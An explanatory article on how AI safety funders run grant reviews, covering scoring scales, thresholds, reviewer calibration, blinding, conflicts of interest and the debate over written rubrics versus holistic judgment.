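# How AI safety funders review grant applications: scoring, blinding and conflicts of interest

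## What happens in a grant review round, and who runs them

Grant review is how a funder decides which applications to approve. In AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, a handful of wealthy donors supply most of the money, and governments have joined them more recently. The grants pay for research, policy work, training programmes and new organisations. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend such grants, and that together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. He had just left a grantmaking job at the field's largest funder, but he had low confidence in his figure, which took him twenty minutes to produce.

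In a review round, a funder collects applications, has reviewers assess them and decides which to fund. Some funders set a deadline and compare everything that arrives before it. Others accept applications all year and consider each as it arrives. Funders also call reviewers fund managers, recommenders or evaluators. A score is the number or letter a reviewer gives an application, and the funding threshold is the combined score above which the funder approves it.

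### One application, from submission to reply

A researcher with a new doctorate in physics wants $40,000 to spend six months testing whether one AI model can detect when another is hiding its reasoning. She and her scores are invented, but the steps in her review follow the practice of real funders.

An applicant begins with a form, probably a short one. *Apply for funding*, the form for Lightcone Commons, a platform shared by several donors, has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what she would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. Under Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical research, applicants first sent 300 words, and only those who passed sent research plans, a timeline and a budget.

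Someone then does a first screening, reading quickly and removing applications that are out of scope or plainly too weak. The Survival and Flourishing Fund screens by requiring applicants to first get a Speculation Grant, an advance that a trusted individual can approve before the round's own reviewers begin. An application without one can enter the round only if a reviewer personally intervenes. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

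Our physicist passes, and her application goes to a lead reviewer, who investigates it first and writes it up for the others. (The Long-Term Future Fund called this person the principal investigator.) He reads her earlier work, writes to a referee and talks to her on a video call. For small grants, Open Philanthropy expected the written proposal and one short call to be enough. He can also change the request. Hazell describes grantmakers who increase or cut parts of a budget, change the length of a grant, or make its second half conditional on milestones, so the physicist might get $20,000 now and the rest once her first experiment works.

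Next the reviewers score the application. Suppose this fund averages scores from 1 to 10 and sets its threshold at 7. The lead reviewer gives 8, a second reviewer gives 7, and a third, who has watched a similar project fail, gives 5. The average is 6.7, which is below the threshold. In discussion the third reviewer learns that the physicist has already run a small pilot that avoids the old problem, and raises the 5 to a 7. That two-point change brings the average to 7.3, and she gets the grant.

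The threshold depends on how much money the fund has, so the physicist's 6.7 might have been enough in a year when it had more. The Long-Term Future Fund once published fictionalised examples of projects at or just below its threshold, and invited readers to donate if they thought the projects were worth funding.

Some funders base the decision almost entirely on the combined score, others treat it as advice, and others have no common score. In Hazell's account of Coefficient Giving, the staff member who investigated a proposal writes a recommendation that senior people must be willing to back, and part of the job is to argue for good grants to executives who don't have time to look into them.

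Legal checks follow, and they can be harder for a $40,000 grant to one person than for a large grant to a university. *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund's account of its closure, lists grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy among those that took disproportionate time and created disproportionate legal risk. The physicist is applying without an organisation. Lightcone Commons would determine whether her work counts as charitable and provide fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a registered charity takes legal responsibility for the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would turn her away unless she had found a sponsor herself.

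Applicants' waiting times vary a lot. Open Philanthropy aimed to respond to the initial 300-word submission within two weeks and to decide within roughly two months of receiving the full proposal. A full Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, although a Speculation Grant usually pays out within a month of approval.

### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Much of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Full-time staff investigate and recommend grants, and also seek out projects nobody has proposed. Its 2025 call for technical proposals, now closed, had a budget of about $40 million and offered grants from $50,000 to $5 million. By March 2026 it had paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to seek out projects themselves. Its largest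 grants are far bigger than those in the technical call. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on $36 million from Coefficient Giving.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises donations by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It recruits outside reviewers for each round and uses a method called the S-process. Reviewers state how much each further dollar to a project is worth, and software simulates the allocation. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) records twelve reviewers and $34.33 million in recommended grants, well over the forecast of $10 to $20 million. The late 2019 round distributed about $2 million. For 2026 the fund estimated $20 to $40 million, again with twelve reviewers in the main round, plus separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. These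 figures include money for work other than AI safety.

The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the usual place for individuals to apply for small grants, closed in the summer of 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. Its reviewers mostly had other jobs in the field and gave the fund a few hours a week, and they decided that their other work mattered more. They direct up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The rest provides initial funding for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and a small full-time team. The new fund takes applications at any time and expects most grants to be under $150,000.

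Lightcone Commons opened in 2026 and had decided its first round by November. Each reviewer ranks projects by priority, and donors choose which reviewers to follow and how far. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving. Reviewers earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them. The organisers expected the first round to pay out $15 to $25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the donors. They plan to hold a new round about every three months.

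In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai ran a smaller and more public experiment, a $1 million round with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Three reviewers made the decisions, anyone could read and comment on most of each application, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. Manifund, a nonprofit platform for funding projects, handled the payments. Some small funds, such as the Corrigibility Research Fund, are run by one person, who can be screener, lead reviewer and decision-maker at once, so an application may get only one score.

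Government grant rounds are closer to ordinary science funding. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 for full proposals and announced 60 grants. The £27 million available for the project includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. New private funders also keep appearing. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a joint call with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million in the autumn, with a first reply in four weeks and a decision in eight.

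### Why these judgments are hard

Few people can judge a proposal on, say, the internal workings of neural networks, and most of them would rather do the research. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough rejected, or left in the queue too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at the same organisation, also blamed slow grantmaking partly on the difficulty of hiring, but added that searches for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. *Closing the LTFF* questions whether reviewing hours are the main constraint and puts more weight on the ability to notice important things that others underrate. Both views may be right, because more staff would shorten a queue without necessarily improving the choices.

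Because expertise is scarce, reviewers and applicants tend to come from the same circle. The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, two of the six main-track reviewers were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was also an applicant. The institute received a recommendation of $1.6 million, of which $46,000 came from the main track. Reviewers this close to applicants know things that an application form doesn't show, but they also have friendships, rivalries and sometimes a financial interest.

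Reviewers also learn slowly, if at all, whether they chose well. Hazell cites a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme. Its first cohort had five people and each cohort now has around 100, but a reviewer at the time would have had little sign of that growth. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. Under those odds, a run of failures is weak evidence of bad judgment. Reviewers learn even less from rejections, since a project that never gets money may never happen.

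Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. By then, most applications were each investigated by a single fund manager, with the chair as a second reader, so the group discussion in the physicist's story had become the exception. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from a blog that funds a wider range of subjects, reports 654 applications and 42 grants. Some of the 612 rejected applications proposed ideas that the organisers could not evaluate in enough depth to feel comfortable. AI models have made applications easier to write, and some funders now use the same models to help sort them. Outside AI safety, The Robertson Trust's *Relaunching our Large Grants* (2026) reports that the Scottish charity closed its large grants to most applicants for several months, citing rising demand, more AI-generated applications and lower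 quality.

More money is probably coming, but it will not arrive steadily. Stan reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI. If so, a crash in AI company values would shrink grant budgets and raise funding thresholds, however good that year's applications were.

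### Three things "blind" can mean

People call grant review "blind" when someone in the process lacks a piece of information, but they do not always mean the same person or the same information.

Applicant-blind review hides applicants' identities from reviewers to keep reputation, friendship or prejudice from influencing their decisions. AI safety funders mostly let reviewers know who is applying. "Who is involved?" is a required question at Lightcone Commons, and Hazell lists judging whether a particular team can carry out its plan as one of a grantmaker's main skills.

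In independent scoring, each reviewer gives a score before seeing any colleague's score or write-up. If the physicist's third reviewer had read the lead reviewer's enthusiastic notes first, he might have started at 7 and never raised the old failure. In open scoring, reviewers can see one another's views before giving their own. A funder can also combine the two, with independent scores first and discussion afterwards. In the S-process, reviewers adjust their valuations as they talk to each other during the round.

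Reviewer anonymity hides reviewers' names from applicants, so that reviewers can be frank without fear of losing a friend or a future employer. Three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve reviewers in 2025 chose to be anonymous. Grantmaking.ai named all three of its reviewers in advance.

A funder can adopt any of these without the other two. In academic journals, "double-blind" review usually means that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The reviewers may still see each other's scores.

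## What a score or a letter grade means

The physicist with the $40,000 project missed the fund's threshold with a score of 6.7 and cleared it with a 7.3. Those scores are a sound basis for a decision only if her three reviewers meant roughly the same thing by an 8 or a 5.

### Rank, value per dollar and the chance of clearing the threshold

A reviewer who gives an application an 8 may mean only that it ranks above those she gave a 7. She may instead be estimating how much good each dollar would do, or the probability that the application would clear the threshold if the fund investigated it fully.

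These can put the same applications in different orders. Suppose a fund measures benefit in invented units and wants at least 10 units for every $1,000. One reviewer believes the following about three applications:

| Application | Total benefit | Benefit per $1,000 | Chance of clearing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist's study, $40,000 | 480 | 12 | 95% |
| New training programme, $50,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20% |
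| Research centre, $400,000 | 4,400 | 11 | 60% |

She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a closer look would show the training programme to be worth 100 units per $1,000, and that otherwise it is worth nothing, so her average estimate is 20 units per $1,000. If she ranks the projects by total benefit, the research centre comes first. If she ranks them by value per dollar, the training programme comes first and the centre last. If she ranks them by their chance of clearing the threshold, the physicist comes first and the training programme last.

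A fund with a limited budget should care most about value per dollar. Ten grants like the physicist's would cost as much as the research centre and produce 4,800 units instead of 4,400. The chance of clearing the threshold is useful for deciding what to investigate next, but using it as the final score puts long shots at a disadvantage. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a sister of the Long-Term Future Fund, wants to fund some long shots. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, it will back work with a high risk of failure if success could be valuable enough.

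Some funders use scores only to rank applicants. EA Grants, an earlier programme for small projects, rejected 413 of its 722 applications in a first round. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* explains that staff then combined several weighted scores into one number for each remaining applicant and ranked the applicants by that number.

Lightcone Commons doesn't use scores. Instead, each reviewer enters a funding order. A reviewer might fund project Alpha until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar to Beta, then fund both until another dollar to either would do no more good than a dollar to Gamma, and so on until the money runs out. This ranks dollars rather than whole projects, so a project's first $50,000 can rank first and its next $100,000 much lower. The reviewer never has to state how much better Alpha is than Beta.

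### The Long-Term Future Fund's scale

At the Long-Term Future Fund, the lead reviewer scored each application from −5 to +5, and other fund managers could add their own scores. To be funded, an application needed an average above 2.0 until November 2022, above 2.5 from then until July 2023, and above 2.9 after that. The fund has since closed, but the ARM Fund also averages scores from −5 to +5 and says its threshold is "likely" between 2.5 and 3.

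In 2023 Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, ranked the previous six months' applications by average score. He then worked down the list, adding up what the grants would cost, to find the threshold that each possible budget would support. He and his colleague Linch Zhang picked real applications at random from each budget level and blended them into fictional ones, some of which appear here:

| Money for six months | Threshold | Fictional grant that the extra money would pay for |
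|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent machine learning graduate to work with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD, whose earlier grant had produced little, to change research area |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund's managers doubt matters much |

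The difference between a threshold of 2.5 and one of 2.0 was therefore about $2.5 million over six months. Zhang also described a common kind of borderline applicant: a recent graduate of a leading university, with some evidence of commitment to the field, who wants a stipend for a research project that the fund's managers don't find compelling. He thought the median application of this kind would score a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0, so its chances depended on the month it arrived. Zhang (2023) explained in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the fund was holding applications that beat the old threshold but not the new one, hoping more money would come in, and was trying to refer them to other funders.

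Parikh and Zhang warned that the scores were imprecise except near the threshold. Reviewers were generally trying to judge how likely a grant was to reach the threshold, and they took less care over the exact score once that was clear.

This is a sensible use of scarce time. If the threshold is 2.9, the fund approves an application whether it scores 4.1 or 4.6, so an extra afternoon spent refining that score doesn't affect the decision. The same afternoon spent on an application at 2.7 might change the outcome. Part-time reviewers with hundreds of applications a year would have made slower or worse decisions on the close cases if they had scored the clear ones precisely.

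The drawback is that the scores are unsuitable for most other purposes. A 4 was not necessarily twice as good as a 2, and the fund did not necessarily prefer a 4.5 to a 4.0. A researcher who later checked whether higher-scoring grants were more successful would be relying partly on differences that the reviewers never meant seriously. The scores also become less reliable when the budget changes sharply. Parikh and Zhang included a case in which the fund raised only $100,000. It would then have had to choose among its highest-scoring applications, which its reviewers had taken the least trouble to separate.

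When money was short, the fund raised its cutoff. If a score expressed only the chance of reaching the threshold, the fund could have kept the cutoff fixed and asked reviewers to score more harshly. Raising the cutoff treats a 2.4 as the same quality of project in any year. But reviewers in early 2022 were deciding whether applications reached 2.0, and reviewers in late 2023 whether they reached 2.9, so a 2.4 may not mean the same thing in both periods.

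### Letters and verbal bands

Letter grades rank applications, but they don't show whether the gap between an A and a B is as large as the gap between a B and a C. To average the grades, a fund has to assume how these gaps compare.

Suppose one application gets an A and a C while another gets two Bs. If the fund counts A as 4, B as 3 and C as 2, both average 3. If it counts an A as 10 because it considers As rare finds, the first application averages 6 and ranks higher. If it instead counts a C as 0 because it thinks a C signals a serious flaw, the first application averages 2 and ranks lower. The reviewers' opinions are the same in all three cases. A fund can avoid the conversion by using a rule that depends only on the order of the grades, such as approving anything with no grade below B, or at least choose the conversion before it sees the grades.

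Published accounts of AI safety rounds mostly describe numbers or unspecified ratings. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) mentions reviewers' scores but gives no scale. Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, about a round that covered many subjects, refers to ratings with a highest and a lowest possible value. Neither account mentions letters. The Corrigibility Research Fund uses three verbal bands, and averaging them would raise the same problem as averaging letters.

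Written descriptions can also make numerical scores clearer. Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research competitions, gives its judges a scale from 1 to 5 with a description of each level. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes using it to judge eight entries from a three-day event. A 3 means "solid hackathon work", and a 5 should go to no more than about 5–10% of projects on any one dimension. The expected frequency is especially useful because judges can compare their own scores with it. Schipper gave no 5s, which is consistent with that frequency, since eight entries should produce one at most. A grant fund could do the same, but it would have to base the expected frequency on its own past applications.

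### When reviewers use the same scale differently

Even with clear definitions, some reviewers spread their scores across the whole scale and others stay within a narrow part of it. For example, two invented reviewers, Mara and Joel, score five applications from −5 to +5. They rank the applications in the same order, but Joel gives extreme scores more freely than Mara. The last two columns show what happens if Mara reverses her ranking.

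| Application | Mara | Joel | Average | Mara reversed | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2.5 | 3 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| D | 1.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| E | 1 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Joel's scores are four times as spread out as Mara's, which does little harm to the order while the two agree. But if Mara reverses her ranking, the averages still follow Joel's order, from A down to E. With a threshold of 2.9, the fund would approve A even though Mara now ranks it last of the five. The wider spread gives Joel four times her influence on the order, although nobody decided to give him more.

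A common correction is to standardise. The fund takes each score, subtracts that reviewer's own average and divides by that reviewer's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

standardised score = (score − reviewer's average) ÷ reviewer's standard deviation

Mara's scores have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, while Joel's have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.83. After the correction, both reviewers' scores are 1.41 for A, 0.71 for B, 0 for C, −0.71 for D and −1.41 for E. If Mara reversed her ranking, all five applications would average zero. This tie is fair when two equally trusted reviewers completely disagree. Replacing each score with a rank from 1 to 5 gives the same tie.

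Both corrections can discard real information. Joel may have given E a −3 because he found a serious danger in it, but standardising turns his score into the same −1.41 as Mara's lukewarm 1, and ranking turns both into fifth place. Standardising also assumes that every reviewer received an equally good batch. If one reviewer happened to get the best applications, her average one would be treated like everyone else's average one. In a small fund the calculation can also fail. If a reviewer gives all three of her applications a 4, her standard deviation is zero, and standardising would require dividing by it.

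Corrected scores also no longer correspond to a fixed threshold. A standardised score of 0 means "average for this reviewer", and an application with that score might be well worth funding in a good year but not in a bad one. The correction suits a round with a deadline, several scores per application and a set budget. It suits the later Long-Term Future Fund much less, because applications arrived all year and a single fund manager investigated most of them.

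The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, uses rankings to correct for differences between panels. For most of its standard research grants, NIH converts an application's score into a percentile by comparing it with the scores the same panel gave in that cycle and the previous two. Applicants therefore aren't penalized for being assigned to a harsh panel. However, a reviewer who uses a wide range of scores can still dominate a panel's ranking, and a panel that attracts unusually strong applications looks average. Pooling three cycles makes the comparison more stable, and a small fund could do the same.

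Ranks can also be informative when the scores behind them are very inaccurate. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six AI models score 2,267 British research applications. The individual scores were inaccurate, but after Yusuf averaged them and converted them to ranks, the best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from expert reviewers' average scores. That is a modest relationship, since 0 would mean no relationship and 1 an identical order.

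A high correlation between reviewers doesn't show that they use the scale in the same way. Mara and Joel's original scores have a correlation of 1. In Astral Codex Ten's round, the ratings of five biology reviewers had a correlation of 0.55. This suggests that they partly agreed on which proposals were better, but not whether one reviewer's top rating meant as much as another's. Three proposals got the highest possible rating from one reviewer and the lowest from another. Averaging the ratings would have made these look like proposals that everyone found mediocre.

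Extreme scores matter even more on a scale that includes negative scores. With a threshold of 2.9, a single −5 prevents approval unless at least five people score the application, since three 5s and a −5 average only 2.5. That might suit a fund such as ARM, which tries to screen out projects with a substantial chance of doing serious harm. But a reviewer who uses −5 to mean "poor" can block an application as easily as one who reserves it for "dangerous".

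One person's use of a scale can also change within an evening. Before submitting his scores for Apart Research, Schipper compared the first four reports he had judged with the last four. His average for presentation had risen from 2.50 to 3.25. With four reports in each half, the total difference was three points, and better reports late in the pile could have caused it. He reread the first four and decided he had judged two of them too harshly. He had written one sentence explaining each report's score, so he didn't have to rely on memory when checking. Standardising a reviewer's whole batch would not have fixed this, because the shift happened within the batch.

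### Coarse and fine scales

Until 2009, NIH reviewers scored applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, which gave them 41 possible scores. NIH averaged the scores and multiplied by 100, so an application might end up with 253. In *Scoring System and Procedure* (2009), NIH argued that even its most experienced reviewers could not reliably make 41 distinctions of merit. It also found that scores were increasingly bunching at the good end, and that a three-digit result looked more precise than it was.

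The replacement scale has nine whole numbers. NIH defines 1 as exceptionally strong with essentially no weaknesses, 5 as average, and 9 as having serious weaknesses and very few strengths. The case for stopping at nine came from research on rating scales, which NIH's *Improving Scoring & Transparency Scale* summarises as showing that reliability "drops or fails to increase" when a scale has more than nine points. These are different findings, because a finer scale does damage if reliability drops but is merely useless if reliability fails to increase.

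Scores continued to bunch together. NIH now multiplies the average score by 10 and reports that many applications fall between 20 and 40, often with many ties at exactly 20 and 30, because some reviewers use only part of the range. When NIH (2017) asked reviewers about their training materials, 68% found them very or somewhat useful, but several commented that reviewers needed training in how to use the full scale. *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches at the National Institutes of Health*, by Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues, describes a concern among NIH staff that the nine-point scale had in effect shrunk to half as many points for the more competitive applications. As a possible remedy, they tested two ways of having reviewers rank applications.

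NIH's experience is a good reason to distrust decimals, but it is weaker evidence that a nine-point scale leads to better funding decisions. It also comes from panels, where averaging many whole-number scores restores some of the detail. A small AI safety fund has fewer scores to average. If two reviewers use whole numbers, their average can be 2.5 or 3.0 but nothing in between. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 2.9 would then change no decisions, because applications had to exceed 2.5 and so already needed a 3.0. Half points would let such a fund make finer distinctions between applications near the threshold, where it most needs them.

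## Written criteria or overall judgment

AI safety funders mostly rely on overall judgment to score applications, even when they publish a list of things they care about. A reviewer reads the whole application and decides that it feels like a 7, for example. Other funders use a rubric, which sets out in advance what earns how many points, and the reviewer adds up the points for the plan, the applicant's record and the budget.

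In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that the funders were making a serious mistake. He had a direct interest in the matter. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety legislation. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had all refused to fund the group, which stopped work because it could no longer pay its staff. He also thinks the field spends too much on research and too little on advocacy, so he expected better procedures to move money towards groups like his. But he had experience with rubrics from five years of work on yearly grant rounds for homelessness services in about 30 US counties, all of which used points.

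### The argument and the replies

Green-Lowe's first premise is that unwritten criteria let reviewers decide by personal taste. He argued that reviewers who never have to connect a decision to a stated principle will drift towards what they find familiar, and that because most AI safety reviewers come from research, they will favour it over lobbying. He offered his rejection letters as evidence. Open Philanthropy doubted his group's political skills without explaining how it had judged them, and Longview gave no specific criticism. He didn't think the Long-Term Future Fund's scale from −5 to +5 helped, because reviewers were still scoring their personal impressions.

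A vague letter is weak evidence that the funder had no detailed reasons for its decision, since it may not have shared them. Open Philanthropy had at least some written guidance for its staff. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) lists questions about a project's leadership, size and cost-effectiveness, the staff member's own reservations, and predictions of how the grant would turn out. Such questions make a reviewer think about each subject but don't specify how much each answer should count.

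Written criteria can also reflect evaluators' personal preferences. In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites, marked others as facing a high bar, and admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. Awarding points for starred topics would have made that preference more rigid. Green-Lowe responds that people can at least criticise a bias they can see. He criticised Ability Central, a disability funder, for a rubric that awards five times as many points for having disabled people in the leadership as for clearly explaining why the project is needed.

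A Long-Term Future Fund manager, asked whether the fund had formal criteria, replied that no functional fund in the world did. NIH and many foundations have formal criteria, so this is wrong unless they don't count as functional. The manager also made a better argument, that the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different principles and so had no single set of criteria to write down. A common rubric could have removed the variety the fund wanted.

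Green-Lowe suggested that in such a fund each reviewer could publish personal criteria instead. A reviewer at Lightcone Commons has since done something close to this. In *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, the reviewer counts it against a project if it mainly trains people who go on to work at AI companies, and admits to preferring applicants whose good work they have already seen. Applicants can learn a lot from this document, although it doesn't use a points system.

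The second premise is that the field gives reviewers too little feedback to correct their taste. A malaria funder can look at infection rates, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a policy paper prevented. But in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) count hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and claim more than a decade of learning from the results, helped by private information that grantees share with funders. They were advertising their own team, but the claim is plausible for intermediate results, such as whether a training programme's graduates got jobs in the field. Staff still can't find out how much those jobs reduced the risk of disaster.

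When a commenter objected that a funder can follow the progress of an advocacy campaign in detail, Green-Lowe agreed that he had spoken too loosely. He suggested counting favourable press mentions, endorsements in congressional press releases, and edits to bills. Reviewers could score these measures with a rubric, but the measures would also let a reviewer without one learn from experience, which weakens the premise.

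His third premise is that rubrics work elsewhere. In the homelessness rounds, a programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Where no number was available, the organisers described in detail what they wanted, and independent judges decided how well each applicant met that description. But federal law required this procedure, so its use doesn't show that it picked better projects. An apartment is also most of what a housing funder wants to buy, whereas a meeting with a senator's staff is only a step towards what an AI safety funder wants.

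One Long-Term Future Fund manager once hoped to avoid this problem with a common unit, the micro-doom, equal to a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100 micro-dooms. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that reviewers mostly had to make qualitative judgments. Green-Lowe thinks even a rough estimate would be better than none, provided reviewers are honest about the uncertainty.

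He concludes from these premises that funders should publish weighted criteria, make some of them measurable, and total the points for every application. He thinks a funder should ignore the total if it still disagrees after writing down why the points are misleading. This exception answers much of the complaint about rigidity and makes the proposal much milder than his criticism of the funders.

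Green-Lowe estimated that designing and explaining rubrics for Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants would cost about $600,000 a year, or about 0.5% of its giving in that area. He had sent his draft to five large funders, and several corrected factual errors. The commenter who replied most fully on behalf of funders wrote that few qualified people want to review grants full time, and that a part-time reviewer takes as long to vet as a full-time one. Green-Lowe asked whether experienced staff from ordinary foundations could check budgets and targets while part-time advisers judged the science. That might work for a large funder, but a fund with three part-time reviewers needs a rubric short enough for them to finish.

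### What "holistic" means in practice

Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for the AI governance grants that Green-Lowe had in mind. In its Open Philanthropy call, staff promised to evaluate applications "holistically", with six main considerations:

- a plausible account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk (its theory of change)
- a record of similar work, or other signs of promise
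- good strategic judgment under uncertainty
- awareness of the project's own risks
- a reasonable budget, including the time the project would take from other people
- a suitable scale, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant

Open Philanthropy wrote six criteria for a grant call that closed in January 2026. The first three mattered most when staff read the short initial submissions. Staff did not assign points to any of the six, and they warned that the list was incomplete. The criteria are still online, unchanged, under the organisation's new name.

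To see what a points rubric would change, suppose a fund scores applications out of 100 and compares the physicist with someone who wants to make videos explaining AI risk.

| Criterion | Points available | Physicist | Video maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Research record | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Budget | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 53 |

The physicist wins easily. But if the fund had written "record of doing this kind of work" instead of "research record", the video maker's large audience might have earned 35 points, for a total of 83. The fund chose which kind of record to count before it saw either application. A reviewer using overall judgment could have chosen after reading both, either for a good reason or because they enjoyed the videos.

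Adding points would also give 70, the same score as the physicist's, to an applicant with a perfect record, a perfect budget and no theory of change. A reviewer judging holistically would probably reject that project. A rubric can also reject it if it sets a minimum for each criterion or multiplies some of the scores. In a 2026 call for AI forecasting tools, Coefficient Giving's two key criteria were the chance that a project succeeds and its effect on important decisions if it does. Those two ought to be multiplied, because a project with no chance of success is worth nothing however large its effect would have been.

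For its grants in general, Coefficient Giving still relies on written argument. Its *Grantmaking Process* page says that a typical investigation takes one to three months, after which the investigator submits a detailed case and discusses it with the senior staff who must approve it. The page mentions no scores. Having to make a written case forces reviewers to give reasons, which is half of what Green-Lowe wanted. But without a common scoring scale, it is hard to check whether staff held a research group and a lobbying group to the same standard.

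Smaller funders publish criteria too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* include a project's importance, its feasibility, and the likelihood that someone else would soon do similar work. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) favour projects with concrete milestones within one to three years, because the institute thinks AI may soon match human abilities. Researchers with ten-year plans can therefore see before applying that they may be a poor fit.

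### Gaming the criteria and missing the unusual project

Applicants can also learn from published criteria what to fake. One funder told Green-Lowe that if reviewers counted congressional meetings, advocacy groups would book pointless ones with junior staff. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Green-Lowe replied that a funder can score the quality of meetings as well as the number. He compared published criteria to a food inspector's checklist, where restaurant owners know what is on the list but the easiest way to pass is still to clean the kitchen.

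The comparison works for criteria that are hard to fake, such as an audited count of past graduates or working code. It works badly for a "clear theory of change", which an applicant can now get from an AI model in a minute. A fund worried about gaming could therefore publish all its criteria but give most of the points to things the applicant has already done. This would disadvantage newcomers, who haven't done much yet.

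Written criteria can count against unusual projects. The Long-Term Future Fund was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos about AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside papers and long blog posts. It made the first grant partly to learn whether videos could work at all. The ARM Fund, run by people from the same team, counts this among the team's better grants. Miles would probably have scored low on a rubric based on past successes.

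Written criteria can leave room for experiments without foreseeing each one. The ARM Fund, for example, now includes "information value" among its criteria. A fund with a rubric could also set money aside for applications that score badly but have one determined advocate among the reviewers. Open Philanthropy did something similar when it let its programme officers use up to 10% of their grantmaking, subject to basic checks, for projects that its leaders neither supported nor could easily imagine supporting.

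Rubrics also sort only the applications a fund has already received. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, argues that most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding or creating projects far above the funding threshold, rather than from sorting those close to it. If he is right, even a perfect rubric would improve only the less important part of the job. Coefficient Giving has been moving toward finding and creating projects, and in September 2026 it was advertising for founders through its *Project Tailwind*.

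### Evidence from other fields

Psychologists have compared rules with overall judgment since the 1950s. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed around 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as who would succeed in training or return to prison. The formulas almost always did at least as well. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6–16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The advantage of rules is therefore modest, and in many studies the two methods were about equally accurate.

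Setting the weights in a formula usually requires data on past outcomes, and AI safety funders have little. Weighting every factor equally partly avoids this problem. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that equal weights often work nearly as well as the best calculated weights, and better than expert judgment. One of his examples was the selection of doctoral students at the University of Oregon, which is fairly similar to choosing whom to fund. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with faculty's later opinions of the students, compared with 0.48 for an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the quality of the student's previous university. The comparison included only students the committee had accepted, which makes its ratings look worse than they would among all applicants.

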